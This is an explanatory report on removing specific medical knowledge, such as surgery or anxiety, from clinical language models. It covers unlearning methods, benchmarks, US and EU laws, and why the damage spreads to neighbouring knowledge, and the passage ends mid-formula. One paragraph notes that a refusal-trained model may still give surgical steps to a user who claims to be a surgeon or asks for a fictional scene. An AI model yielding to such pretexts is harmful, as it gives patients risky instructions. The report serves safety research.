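# Removing Specific Medical Knowledge from Clinical Language Models

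## What removing a medical domain from a language model means

A language model is a computer program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for each token that might come next, given the text so far, and picks one. A clinical language model is one that developers have adapted to medicine, for tasks such as answering medical questions or helping with a diagnosis. Removing a medical domain means changing such a model so that it loses its knowledge of one area of medicine, such as surgery, and performs as before on everything else.

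*Hierarchical Dual-Strategy Unlearning for Biomedical and Healthcare Intelligence* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital whose model should recognise the common symptoms of a brain tumour but should not give the steps for surgically removing one. The paper gives patient safety and regulatory compliance as the reasons. This report uses the case as an example throughout.

### Where the knowledge sits

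Most clinical models begin as general ones. In *AMNESIA*, Davoudi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) started with Llama 3-8B, a general model with about eight billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that turn input text into probabilities. They trained it further on 8,820 patient notes, and then on 52,920 question-and-answer pairs drawn from those notes.

Every stage of training works the same way. The model assigns a probability to the token that comes next in the training text, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. Suppose a note reads "morning headaches and vomiting". If the model gave "vomiting" a probability of 0.6, the loss is about 0.5, and if it gave 0.05, the loss is about 3. The training program then calculates which small change to each parameter would lower the loss, makes all those changes at once, and moves on to the next piece of text.

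During training, a sentence about tumour headaches shifts a great many parameters slightly, and sentences about migraine, meningitis and skull anatomy shift the same ones, so no fact is written to a particular place. A hospital can delete a file because its storage system records where the file is, but a language model has no such record for its knowledge of surgery. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) conclude in *SoK*, a review of the field, that permanently removing knowledge requires modifying the parameters. Rathi and Radford (2026) observe in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that the internal organisation of these models is poorly suited to removing one capability after training.

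Deleting the hospital's own training files would not help much either, because the general model was trained on web text, some of it medical, before anyone adapted it.

### The forget set, the retain set and the basic objective

Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained model lose chosen knowledge, or the influence of chosen training data, without retraining it from scratch. *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (Cao and Yang, 2015) introduced the term and applied the idea to recommendation systems, spam filters and malware detectors. Retraining one malware detector to remove a single bad example took more than a day, while the paper's method took less than a second. The method rewrites the learning algorithm so that it depends on the data only through a few stored sums, then subtracts the bad example's contribution from each sum. This doesn't work for a language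 model, because each training update depends on the parameters produced by all earlier updates.

Researchers therefore usually keep training the model with a changed goal, which requires two collections of text. The forget set holds examples of what the model should lose, and the retain set holds examples on which it should perform as before. Zhang and colleagues put every exam question labelled "surgery" into the forget set and all the others into the retain set. For the hospital's model, a question on the order of steps in a tumour resection belongs in the forget set, and one on early signs of a tumour belongs in the retain set.

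The basic objective combines the two:

$$\theta' = \arg\min_{\theta}\; L_r(\theta) - \lambda L_f(\theta)$$

Here θ is the model's parameters, θ′ is their values after unlearning, $L_r$ is the loss on the retain set and $L_f$ is the loss on the forget set. Minimising $L_r$ keeps the model good at predicting the retained text. Because $L_f$ is subtracted, minimising the whole expression also makes the model worse at predicting the forgotten text. The number λ sets how much weight forgetting gets relative to retention. When λ is zero, the formula describes ordinary training on the retained examples. The higher λ is, the more retained performance the procedure will trade for forgetting.

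### Two methods

Gradient ascent is the most direct way to pursue the forgetting half of the objective. It reverses the ordinary training update on the forget set, moving the parameters in the direction that raises the loss. Zhang and colleagues multiply each example's contribution to an update by −1 if it is a surgical question and usually by +1 if it is not. If the model gave the correct next step of a resection a probability of 0.6 before these updates, they lower that probability.

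Gradient ascent methods have no natural stopping point. As the probability of the right token approaches zero, the loss grows without limit, so a program that maximises it can continue long after the knowledge is inaccessible. Ren and colleagues describe the method as very sensitive to its settings and prone to degrading the whole model. The usual remedy is a retain term, which can be normal training on retained examples or a penalty when the model's predictions on those examples drift from the original model's. This does not always work. When Davoudi and colleagues combined gradient ascent with the drift penalty to make their model forget randomly chosen patients, it forgot them, but its usefulness on the remaining patients fell to about zero and it produced strings of repeated tokens.

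Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) leaves the output probabilities alone and works on the model's internal states, the long lists of numbers that each layer of the model computes for each token. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced it to remove knowledge useful for biological weapons and cyberattacks. Its loss also has two parts:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\lVert h(t) - c\,u \rVert^2 \;+\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\,\lVert h(t) - h_0(t) \rVert^2$$

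In this formula, h(t) is the internal state for token t at one chosen layer, and h₀(t) is the state the original model computes for the same token. The vector u is a fixed random direction, and c sets how far along u the target point lies. On forget text, training moves the states towards that point, which leaves little information that the later layers can use. On retain text, it keeps the states close to their original values, and α sets how strongly. Li and colleagues found that they needed to update only three layers. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) showed that the procedure lowers the model's confidence in the tokens it generates, so that it gives wrong or nonsensical answers.

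Li and colleagues collected retain text on neighbouring subjects, such as general biology, but used ordinary encyclopaedia text instead because RMU worked better when the retain text had little in common with the forget text. This choice matters for medicine because the text most worth protecting in a hospital's model has a lot in common with the forget text.

The two methods also have different aims. Ren and colleagues class gradient ascent as an attempt at removal, which means taking the knowledge out of the parameters. They class RMU as suppression, which means the model may still hold the knowledge but behaves as though it did not. Li and colleagues themselves accept that RMU may hide knowledge more than erase it, because it changes so few layers.

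### Removing a subject and removing a patient

In medicine, "unlearning" can refer to two different requests, which *From Domains to Instances* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) formally distinguishes. Domain-level removal targets everything that belongs to one coherent subject. Instance-level removal targets particular statements or passages. The paper's examples include clinical records, and in medicine "record-level removal" is a plainer name.

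The surgery experiment by Zhang and colleagues is domain-level removal. Davoudi and colleagues study record-level removal. They select between 5% and 25% of the patients in their collection and try to make the model forget those patients' notes. They wrote their test questions to be answerable only from the particular patient's details, not from general medical knowledge. In some of their tests, all the selected patients have the same disease, such as cancer. This is still record-level removal, because the model should forget those patients' histories but keep its general medical knowledge of cancer.

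A record-level request might concern one woman who had a brain tumour operation last March and has withdrawn her consent, in which case the hospital can list every document about her. A domain-level request concerns how surgeons remove brain tumours in general, and no one can list every sentence that teaches it. Xu and colleagues add that the target should extend beyond sentences in the training data, because a paraphrase that never appears there can carry the same information.

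### The retrained model as the standard

Researchers judge whether removal has succeeded by comparison with the model that would have resulted from training without the unwanted data. Ren and colleagues define unlearning as getting the model's output probabilities as close as possible to those of this retrained model. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) sets out the strictest version, exact unlearning, which requires the procedure to yield the same distribution of parameters as retraining, allowing for the randomness in both. Matching the retrained model's answers on a finite list of prompts would not be enough.

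By this standard, the ideal model can still discuss the forgotten subject and answer some questions about it correctly. A model trained without any accounts of brain tumour resection would still have learned about anatomy, so it could work out that the surgeon has to open the skull before reaching the tumour. If an unlearned model does much better than such a model on surgical questions, some of the surgical training is still there. If it does much worse, the procedure has also removed knowledge that belonged to other subjects.

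The comparison is feasible for a single patient's notes, at least when the notes were added in the final stage of training, because a developer can repeat that stage without them. It is very hard for a subject such as surgery. Outside researchers rarely have the full training text of a large model, and retraining one is expensive even for those who do. Someone would also have to find all the surgical text. Surgical knowledge appears in textbooks, but also in news reports, court judgments, patients' forum posts and novels, and a forget set made from convenient sources will miss much of it. A model can learn from the small traces that remain. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English documents, picked up basic French from short French phrases scattered through them.

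The closest thing to a proper reference comes from Rathi and Radford's experiments. They trained models from scratch on web text, excluding content that an automatic classifier marked as medical, and their largest models scored at about the level of guessing on medical exam questions. But they excluded medicine as a whole rather than a single specialty, and their largest models had 1.8 billion parameters, compared with three billion in the model from which Zhang and colleagues removed surgery.

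Zhang and colleagues list "complete retraining" among the methods they compare. But they ran all their experiments on a consumer graphics card, with three passes over the data for every method, which is not enough to repeat the original training of a three-billion-parameter model. Their retrained model almost certainly just skipped the surgical questions in the last stage of training, and so kept whatever it had learned about surgery from earlier text.

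### The two question sets and how to read the scores

Tests of domain removal in medicine rely on two collections of multiple-choice questions. *MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) contains questions from two Indian entrance exams for postgraduate medical training and from mock tests for them. Its abstract gives the size as more than 194,000, but the final set has 193,155 questions: 182,822 for training, 4,183 for development and 6,150 for testing. Each question has four options and one of 21 labels, which consist of 20 subjects and "Unknown". *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) reports 682 test questions labelled "Unknown", more than the 501 under surgery.

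Zhang and colleagues used 4,183 questions, exactly the size of the development part. They count 15 specialties and 782 surgical questions in it. Researchers often use the development part because the test part has no public answer key, and the results in *Enhancing Retrieval Augmentation via Adversarial Collaboration* (2025) also come from it.

MedMCQA's surgery label does not cover every field in which doctors operate. Orthopaedics, ophthalmology, obstetrics and gynaecology, and ear, nose and throat have their own labels. One question describes a deaf ten-year-old boy whom hearing aids have not helped, and the right answer is a cochlear implant, which a surgeon has to fit. That question could be labelled either surgery or ear, nose and throat. If it is labelled ear, nose and throat, the rule that Zhang and colleagues use puts it among the knowledge to keep. The same rule could also put a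 question about the symptoms of a brain tumour in the forget set, if the labeller was thinking of the surgeon who would see the patient.

The mental health questions come from *MHQA* (Racha, Joshi and colleagues, 2025), which has about 58,600 questions, also with four options each, on anxiety, depression, trauma and obsessive-compulsive disorder. Close to 15,900 concern anxiety, which Zhang and colleagues tried to remove. The language model GPT-4o-mini wrote the questions from abstracts of published research, and three psychologists checked 2,475 of them. For the rest, the model compared the answers with reference texts where it found a close enough match. A score on MHQA therefore reflects knowledge of research findings, as a language model extracted them, more than knowledge of what a clinician would ask.

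Guessing gets 25% of four-option questions right, so a model that had truly lost a subject should score near this chance level. For example, in Racha and colleagues' results, BERT, an older and much smaller language model, got 30.3% of their expert-checked questions right before any training on the subject, and a version trained on mental health posts from Reddit got 23.9%. On a test of only 100 questions, a pure guesser will often score anywhere between about 17% and 33%. A score clearly below that range is a warning sign, because a model needs some trace of which option is correct to avoid it more often than a guesser would.

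Researchers normally report two accuracies, one on the forgotten subject and one on retained subjects. When Li and colleagues applied RMU to Zephyr, a seven-billion-parameter model, its accuracy on their biosecurity questions fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, while its accuracy on MMLU, a general exam covering 57 subjects, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. Both figures are needed because a model that produces gibberish also scores at chance on the forgotten subject. Even together they can mislead, because the accuracy on retained subjects is an average. The hospital's model could keep nearly all of its accuracy on non-surgical questions and still get the few questions about the signs of a brain tumour wrong.

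## Why a clinical model might be made to forget

Removing a subject from a clinical model takes work and can damage related knowledge, so a hospital needs a good reason to try it. It may want to keep procedural instructions away from patients, keep a chatbot within its permitted scope, withdraw outdated guidance, honour requests to delete records, or limit its liability. These aims require different changes to the model, and a method that suits one can be useless for another.

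### Keeping procedural instructions from patients

A patient-facing system often has to help someone decide whether a symptom is urgent, but it rarely has to explain how to perform surgery. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model could triage patients more safely if it lost the steps of a tumour resection but kept its knowledge of diagnosis.

The usual alternative is to train the model to refuse such questions. But the model still contains the steps, and a user may get them by claiming to be a surgeon or asking for a realistic scene in a novel. Removing the steps prevents this, however the user words the request. This advantage matters most when the hospital cannot supervise the system, for example if it gives patients an app that runs entirely on their phones.

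People can try to drain an abscess, stitch a cut or pull out a catheter at home, and competent-sounding instructions might encourage them. These examples illustrate the danger better than brain surgery, because nobody can remove their own brain tumour. Zhang and colleagues report no case of a patient harmed this way and no estimate of how often it happens, so their safety argument rests on plausibility alone.

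The knowledge the hospital wants to withhold is also much narrower than a specialty. Suppose a patient at home after a tumour operation notices clear fluid leaking from the wound. It could be the fluid that surrounds the brain, which needs urgent attention. A system that has lost all its surgical knowledge may not recognise the problem. The hospital would want to withhold the sequence of steps in an operation but keep what surgeons know about complications, aftercare and when to operate. A forget set built from the "surgery" label does not separate the two.

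### Keeping a system within its permitted scope

Some systems are allowed to discuss a condition but not treat it. Lawmakers have drawn this line most explicitly in mental health. The Colorado House Democrats quoted their member Gretchen Rydin as saying that patients mistake chatbots for legitimate therapy.

There is a reasonable case for removing treatment knowledge from a model that is meant only to inform. A conversation about anxiety can move by small steps from explaining a panic attack to coaching the user through a course of treatment, and the operator may not notice the change. A model that knows little about anxiety treatment would be less able to coach. Zhang and colleagues instead justify their anxiety experiment by saying that mental health conditions demand stronger privacy protection. That reason does not fit the experiment, because the questions test general knowledge of anxiety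 disorders, not private information about patients.

What the law requires depends on the state. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* took effect on 1 August 2025. It bars anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Those professionals may not let AI:

- make therapeutic decisions independently
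- interact with clients in any form of therapeutic communication
- produce treatment plans without their review and approval
- detect emotions or mental states.

Each violation can cost up to $10,000. Self-help and educational materials are exempt if they do not purport to offer therapy.

The Act's definition of therapeutic communication includes emotional support, reassurance and empathy in response to distress, when given in a clinical or professional setting. A model could lose every fact about anxiety disorders and still write a reassuring reply, so removing those facts would not keep a clinic compliant with the Act. Illinois also lets professionals use AI to prepare therapy notes, follow clients' progress in anonymised data and find referrals. A model without knowledge of anxiety would do these jobs badly.

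The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) applies a different test. Since 1 July 2025, an AI provider may not offer people in Nevada a system that is "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it. The provider also may not claim, or program the system to claim, that the system can give such care or is a therapist. Clinicians may use AI only for administrative support, such as scheduling, billing and managing session notes, and must check what it produces from those notes. The law exempts self-help products, much as Illinois does, and sets a maximum penalty of $15,000 per violation. On this wording, a general model that knows a great deal about anxiety appears to be lawful, because the restrictions depend on how a system is programmed and presented rather than on what it knows.

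More states followed in 2026. Ruder (2026), in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, adds Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont to Illinois and Nevada, though "ban" is too strong a word for some of them. According to the National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy* (2026), Tennessee only prohibits presenting AI as a therapist. Colorado prohibits this too, and from January 2027 it will stop health plans from paying for AI psychotherapy, but it does not forbid companies from offering mental health chatbots. Its restrictions on clinicians are tighter, as the Colorado General Assembly's *Psychotherapy Artificial Intelligence Restrictions* (2026) requires a professional to take part in real time whenever an AI system communicates therapeutically with a client.

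Maine, Rhode Island and Vermont allow only qualified professionals to provide psychotherapy. Vermont's law exempts work approved by a research ethics or privacy board (Digital Health Insights, 2026). Utah expressly permits mental health chatbots that disclose that they are AI. California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill against AI psychotherapy on 30 September 2026 because he found it too broad. He invited a narrower version, and the bill's author has promised to reintroduce it. From January 2027, a separate California law will bar health facilities, with limited exceptions, from using AI to perform a licensed professional's functions independently.

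The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether software is a medical device mainly by looking at its intended use, which is what the maker means it to do, as shown by its labelling, advertising and design. A chatbot that its maker sells as a treatment for anxiety can therefore be a device, while the same model in a scheduling tool is not. The EU's Medical Device Regulation similarly relies on a product's "intended purpose", which it takes from the manufacturer's label, instructions and sales material. The EU's AI Act adds requirements such as risk management and human oversight for many AI devices.

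None of these laws or rules requires a developer to remove knowledge of a subject from a model. They limit what a system does, what its provider claims about it, and how much a clinician may delegate to it.

New York comes closest to regulating the model itself. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law on 28 October 2026 that restricts chatbots in conversations with under-18s from January 2027. It defines a dozen prohibited features (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*), including content that promotes or helps with suicide, self-harm or eating disorders (El Cronista, 2026, *NY bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids*). Courts can also order a company to delete unlawfully collected data and any AI models trained on it. Such an order depends on how the company obtained its data, and it would delete the whole model, including everything learned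 lawfully.

### Withdrawing outdated guidance

Medical advice changes, and a model's training text contains both the old advice and the new. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (Huang, Quan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from thyroid cancer. When a tumour has invaded nearby tissue and surgeons cannot remove it, the latest US guidelines put immediate radiotherapy or drug treatment first. The previous routine was a whole-body scan with radioactive iodine. A model that recommended the old routine could delay treatment.

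Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, measured how often models choose superseded advice. They linked successive versions of clinical guidelines from the same organisation on the same topic and found 721 differences between a current version and an older one. They turned each difference into a multiple-choice question in which one option matched the current guideline, one matched the older version, two were plausible but matched neither, and the last was "I don't know". They put every question to each model three times, with the options in a different order each time.

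OpenAI's GPT-5 chose the current advice 70.7% of the time, the superseded advice 15.1% of the time, and the two other wrong options together only 2.9% of the time. If its errors had been random guesses, it would have chosen those two options about twice as often as the old advice. It chose them about a fifth as often, which strongly suggests that the old recommendations are still in its parameters. Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, had the highest rate of superseded answers, at 27.1%. Language models extracted the differences between old and current advice and wrote the 721 questions, so some questions may be flawed.

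These results make a fair case for forgetting. Old advice has had more time than new advice to spread through textbooks, reviews and websites. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) searched the public training text of the model OLMo 2 for the titles of medical evidence reviews and found that it mentioned older reviews more often than recent ones. Adding a single new guideline to such a collection barely changes the balance between old and new advice, and removing the old text would change it more.

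Forgetting an outdated answer would not give the model the right one. Vladika and colleagues tested eight models on 512 questions for which a later review had reached a different conclusion from an earlier one. The models gave the outdated answer between 32.0% and 40.6% of the time. For 237 of the questions, the outdated answer was that there was not enough evidence. One question was whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. A 2011 review called for larger trials, and a 2019 review found that the drugs may reduce the risk, though the benefit may be small. A model that still gives the 2011 answer needs to learn the later finding, which unlearning cannot supply.

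Superseded advice can also be worth keeping, because a clinician reading a patient's old record may need to know what the guidelines recommended at the time. Models already do badly at this. When Guan and colleagues changed the year in their questions to that of the older guideline, the models' accuracy was only 25% to 54% of their accuracy on the current one.

Correction, which means replacing the old recommendation with the new one, fits the problem better, but it can make the model perform worse. Huang and colleagues updated a four-billion-parameter model with current cancer guidelines. They tried two knowledge-editing methods, which alter a model's stored facts directly. The model's score on a test based on real conversations with clinicians fell from 0.247 to 0.099 with one and 0.087 with the other. Further training on exam-style questions about the new guidelines worked better. In the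 most successful format, several patient cases shared one list of possible answers. Accuracy on cancer staging rose from 57.6% to 64.8%, and the score on the conversation test rose slightly, to 0.263.

A hospital can also put the new guideline in the prompt instead of changing the model's parameters. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, tested this with 1,709 revised recommendations. The best of their 14 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the revision in 98.0% of its answers and gave a clinically correct recommendation in 91.6%, but applied the revision in full in only 77.9%. An answer might, for example, leave out a condition that decides which patients qualify for a treatment. In a smaller model, an instruction to put the new evidence first reduced the share of answers that kept outdated content from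 5.9% to 4.3%, but barely changed how often the model applied the revision in full.

Whichever method a hospital chooses, it is trying to remove a particular outdated recommendation. Removing all thyroid cancer knowledge from the model would also remove the current advice.

### Honouring requests to delete records

A patient who withdraws consent wants the hospital to stop holding information about them. Deleting the file may not be enough if the hospital has already trained a model on it, because a model can memorise passages of its training text and reproduce them. Of the reasons to make a clinical model forget, this is the only one where the person has asked for the removal itself. Limiting the model's behaviour, for example by teaching it to refuse questions about the patient, cannot fully meet that request because the information stays in the model.

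The legal basis is strongest in the EU. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased in some cases, such as when they withdraw the consent an organisation relied on to use it. The right has exceptions, including for some uses in public health and research. Whether it applies to a trained model depends on whether the model still contains personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, concluded in December 2024 that regulators have to judge this case by case.

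*Hierarchy-Aware Multimodal Unlearning for Medical AI* (Wu, Patil and colleagues, 2025) cites both the GDPR and HIPAA, the US health privacy law, as requiring the removal of individuals' data. HIPAA gives patients a right to see their records and request corrections, but no general right to have them deleted.

Removal requests also vary in size. Wu and colleagues built a test from chest X-rays and their reports that groups the data by institution, patient, imaging study and report section. If a hospital withdraws from a shared project, the model should forget the data from all of that hospital's patients. If one study is labeled with the wrong patient's name, the model should forget that study but keep the same patient's other studies. Davoudi and colleagues also list revised diagnoses and corrected records as reasons for removal.

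Some requests to remove knowledge come from the hospital itself. *Targeted Unlearning Using Perturbed Sign Gradient Methods with Applications on Medical Images* (Nahass, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats unlearning as maintenance, for example when a hospital retires an imaging device or changes a policy. The paper's models classify images, but a hospital could need the same upkeep for a language model.

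New York's power to order the deletion of models strengthens the practical case for making models forget. A company that could prove it had removed the unlawful data from a model might ask a court to let it keep the rest, which would save a great deal of money if the model was expensive to train. It is unclear from published accounts of the law whether a court would agree.

None of these requests is about a medical subject. Removing a model's knowledge of surgery would not reliably remove the notes on one woman's tumour operation, since they also record her age, other illnesses and medicines.

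### Limiting liability

Zhang and colleagues list "liability mitigation" among the benefits of their method but do not develop the argument, which would go roughly as follows. If a patient comes to harm after following a chatbot's instructions, the hospital will have to explain why a system for patients could give those instructions. The hospital would be in a better position if it could show that it had removed the instructions from the model and tested the result than if it had only told the model to refuse. Zhang and colleagues also propose an audit trail from each removal request to a verified model update, which would give the hospital documents to show as evidence.

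Zhang and colleagues cite no judgment, regulator or insurer that has given a hospital credit for unlearning. The Illinois law makes a licensed professional who uses AI for permitted support tasks fully responsible for the system's outputs, whatever the developer did to the model. The state sets penalties according to the harm and the circumstances of the violation, so a clinic could argue that removal showed care, though it would still have violated the law.

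Recent legal action has also focused on conduct. Levy reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that its chatbot hurt children and deceived adults in breach of consumer protection laws. Removing a medical subject from a model would not address a claim of deception. It could also create a new kind of claim if a hospital removed surgical knowledge from its model and the model then failed to warn a patient about a leaking wound.

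A hospital worried about lawsuits over leaked records needs to remove individual patient records from the model, and if it is worried about being sued over bad advice, it needs the advice to be correct. Liability is therefore not a separate reason to remove a whole domain of medical knowledge.

### Which aims call for losing a whole domain

Removing a whole specialty from a model could be justified only as a way to keep procedural instructions from patients, and only if the hospital cannot control how people use the system and the system does not otherwise need the specialty. A hospital that meets the first condition will often fail the second, because the patients it cannot supervise will also ask about their symptoms and recovery. In that case it should aim to remove only the procedural steps, if forgetting can be that selective.

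| Aim | Remedy that fits | Does it call for losing a whole domain? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep procedural instructions from patients | A limit on behaviour, or removal of the procedural steps where the hospital cannot supervise the system | Only if the system needs nothing else from the specialty |
| Stay within a permitted scope | A limit on behaviour | No, because the laws restrict conduct and claims |
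| Withdraw outdated or wrong guidance | Correction | No, because the current guidance would go too |
| Honour requests to delete records | Record-level removal | No, because the request covers particular people's data |
| Limit liability | The remedy for whichever failure could lead to a claim | Only where procedural instructions are the source of the risk and the system needs nothing else from the specialty |

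## The case that a specialty cannot be removed cleanly

A hospital can remove the steps of an operation from a model without losing the surrounding knowledge only if the model stores the two separately. The case against clean removal is that surgery and the rest of medicine share the same facts, words and parameters, so an update that damages one tends to damage the other. Even if a developer could contain the damage, a model that keeps general medicine may be able to reconstruct much of what was removed.

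### What surgery and anxiety share with other subjects

Surgeons rely on many facts that other doctors also need. Before a brain tumour operation, the surgeon needs to know when the patient should stop taking a blood thinner, and a family doctor needs many of the same facts about the drug when a patient takes it for an irregular heartbeat. A fever and a racing pulse suggest infection after an operation for the same reasons as they do in pneumonia. Doctors on every ward reduce morphine when a patient's kidneys fail. The path of the facial nerve matters both to a surgeon operating near the ear and to a neurologist examining a drooping face.

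Anxiety overlaps with other subjects through its symptoms and its drugs. A panic attack can cause palpitations, breathlessness and trembling, and so can an overactive thyroid. A clot in the lung can cause sudden breathlessness and fear. Doctors diagnose panic disorder partly by ruling out such causes, so they need some cardiology and endocrinology (the study of hormones). Drugs such as sertraline are usual first treatments for both anxiety disorders and depression. MHQA puts the two conditions in separate categories, but a question about sertraline's side effects would fit either.

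Zhang and colleagues accept that surgery shares fundamental concepts with other specialties, which makes the boundary hard to draw. They still sort questions by exam label, so a question about blood thinners before an operation could go into the forget set while one about blood thinners for an irregular heartbeat goes into the retain set. Training then pushes the model to get worse at the first question and stay good at the second, although both depend on knowing what the same drug does.

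### How the subjects share words

The suffix "-ectomy" (surgical removal) is an imprecise marker of surgical text because it also appears in questions that have nothing to do with how to operate. For example, a child who has had a splenectomy (removal of the spleen) needs extra vaccines, and a doctor has to know that a patient had a mastectomy to understand her records.

Many models do not have a token for the suffix "-ectomy". *Biomedical Language Models are Robust to Sub-optimal Tokenization* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Sun and Su, 2023) compares how two models divide medical terms. BERT splits "nephrectomy", the removal of a kidney, into "ne", "ph", "re", "ct" and "omy", fragments that also occur in unrelated words. PubMedBERT, which was trained on biomedical text, keeps the word whole, so the token does not show its connection to other terms ending in "-ectomy".

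The model first looks up each token in a table that holds one list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. The table has a single entry for "drain", whether the text is about a tube in a surgical wound or a blocked tear duct. If unlearning surgery changed that entry, the change would also affect every other subject that uses the word.

However, the later layers matter more than the embedding table. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues built a tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, to split words closer to the boundaries between their meaningful parts. It scored 48.5 out of 100 for agreement with human splits, compared with 19.2 for PubMedBERT's tokeniser. A model trained with the new tokeniser recognised medical terms about as well as one trained with the old. The layers above the table evidently assemble a term's meaning from whatever pieces they receive, and they use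 the same parameters to do this for every specialty.

### How one update changes two subjects

The effect of an unlearning update on other knowledge follows from a short calculation. The gradient of a loss is a list with one number for each parameter, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Call the gradient of the loss on the forget set $g_f$ and the gradient on the retain set $g_r$. For a small change Δθ in the parameters, each loss changes by about the dot product of its gradient with Δθ: multiply the matching entries of the two lists and add the results. Gradient ascent with step size s changes the parameters by $s\,g_f$, so

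$$\Delta L_f \approx s\,(g_f\cdot g_f), \qquad \Delta L_r \approx s\,(g_r\cdot g_f)$$

The second expression is the interference term. If it is positive, the forgetting step makes the model worse on the retained text. If it is negative, the step makes the model better on that text, and if it is zero, the step has no first-order effect there. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020) uses the same approximation to estimate how training on one example changes a model's loss on another.

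Suppose a model had only two parameters, with $g_r = (1, 0)$ and $g_f = (0.6, 0.8)$. The retained question depends only on the first parameter, and the surgical question depends on both. With s = 0.1, the step is (0.06, 0.08). The forget loss rises by 0.6 × 0.06 + 0.8 × 0.08 = 0.10, and the retain loss rises by 1 × 0.06 = 0.06. If the gradients stayed the same for 20 steps, the probability of the right token would fall from 0.6 to about 0.08 on the surgical question and to about 0.18 on the retained one. These are rough estimates because real gradients change from step to step.

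An average over the retain set can hide this. Suppose the set has 20 questions. One asks about early signs of a brain tumour and has the gradient above, and the other 19 have no overlap with the surgical question. One step raises the loss on the tumour question by 0.06 but raises the average retain loss by only 0.003, so a penalty on the average would barely reflect the damage.

A developer does not have to step exactly along the forget gradient. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Can It Be?*, worked out when no other small step would do better. They require each step to raise the forget loss by at least Q and limit its length to R. Under the same first-order approximation, they prove that every such step must raise the retain loss when

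$$g_r\cdot g_f \;>\; \lVert g_r\rVert\,\sqrt{\lVert g_f\rVert^2 - Q^2/R^2}$$

where the double bars mean the length of a gradient. The more alike the two gradients are, or the more forgetting the developer demands per step, the sooner this happens. In the two-parameter example with R = 0.1, the step (0, 0.1) raises the forget loss by 0.08 and leaves the retain loss alone. A developer who insists on more than 0.08 per step has to damage the retained question, but one who settles for 0.08 does not. Gradient projection, the main reply to the case in this section, relies on this kind of sideways step.

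The theorem therefore does not show that clean removal is impossible. However, it treats the retain set as a single average, and a hospital needs to protect many different questions. Suppose the gradient of the loss on a surgical question were the average of the gradients for an anatomy question and a question about bleeding. Then a small step would change the surgical loss by the average of its changes to the other two losses, so any step that made the model worse at the surgical question would also make it worse at one or both of the others. Whether real surgical questions come close to this is a question for experiments. A model with billions of parameters has room to store what is particular to each question, which makes clean removal more likely.

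Questions with the same sentence form can produce similar gradients even when the facts they ask about are unrelated. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) describes earlier work in which unlearning most harmed the model's answers to questions similar in form to the forgotten ones. For example, after a model forgot when the Italian historian Benedetto Varchi was born, it did worse on "When was Donald Trump born?" Medical exam questions use a few standard forms across all subjects, such as asking for the most likely diagnosis. A forget set of surgery exam questions could therefore make the model worse at questions of the same form in other specialties.

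Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, measured the interference term in Llama-2-7B while gradient ascent made the model forget facts about invented authors. Over about 60 steps, the harm to other text followed the same course as the forgetting and was about as large or larger. Part of the reason is that gradient ascent weights the update for each token by 1/p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. The weight is 2 when p is 0.5 and 100 when p is 0.01. The procedure therefore pushes hardest on tokens the model has already forgotten, which magnifies even a slight overlap with retained text.

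When Wang and colleagues cancelled this effect by weighting each token by its own probability, the harm to other text became much smaller than the forgetting. So some collateral loss comes from a crude method and would occur whatever subject was being removed. They also found that the embedding table contributed almost nothing to the forgetting or to the harm, which bears on the argument about shared words. The early layers just above it contributed far more than the middle and later ones. They attribute this to general knowledge in the early layers.

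### Why the damage falls on neighbouring knowledge

The interference term suggests that removal will do the most damage to the knowledge most like the target. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, prove this for simple models and demonstrate it in image classifiers. They measure damage against a model retrained without the forgotten examples, so they don't count losses that retraining would also cause.

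Their first result concerns linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of an example's features. The procedure takes one deleted example, $x_f$, and performs gradient ascent on it. Each step moves the weights along $x_f$, so the prediction for another example, $x_q$, moves in proportion to the overlap between the two, written ⟨x_q, x_f⟩. On average, the extra squared error on a retained example, compared with retraining, is

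$$\langle x_q, x_f\rangle^2 \cdot c\,\sigma^2$$

plus a remainder that shrinks as the data grow. Here σ² is the amount of noise in the data, and c depends on the number and size of the steps but not on $x_q$. Because the formula squares the overlap, a retained example with an overlap of 0.6 suffers 36 times as much extra error as one with an overlap of 0.1.

The second result covers random labelling, which trains the model on the forget set with answers chosen at random. The model here is logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum, the score, into a probability. If the training does not also shrink the weights, the gap between the unlearned and the retrained model's scores on a retained example is

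$$\alpha_q^{\top}\,(z_T - z_0)$$

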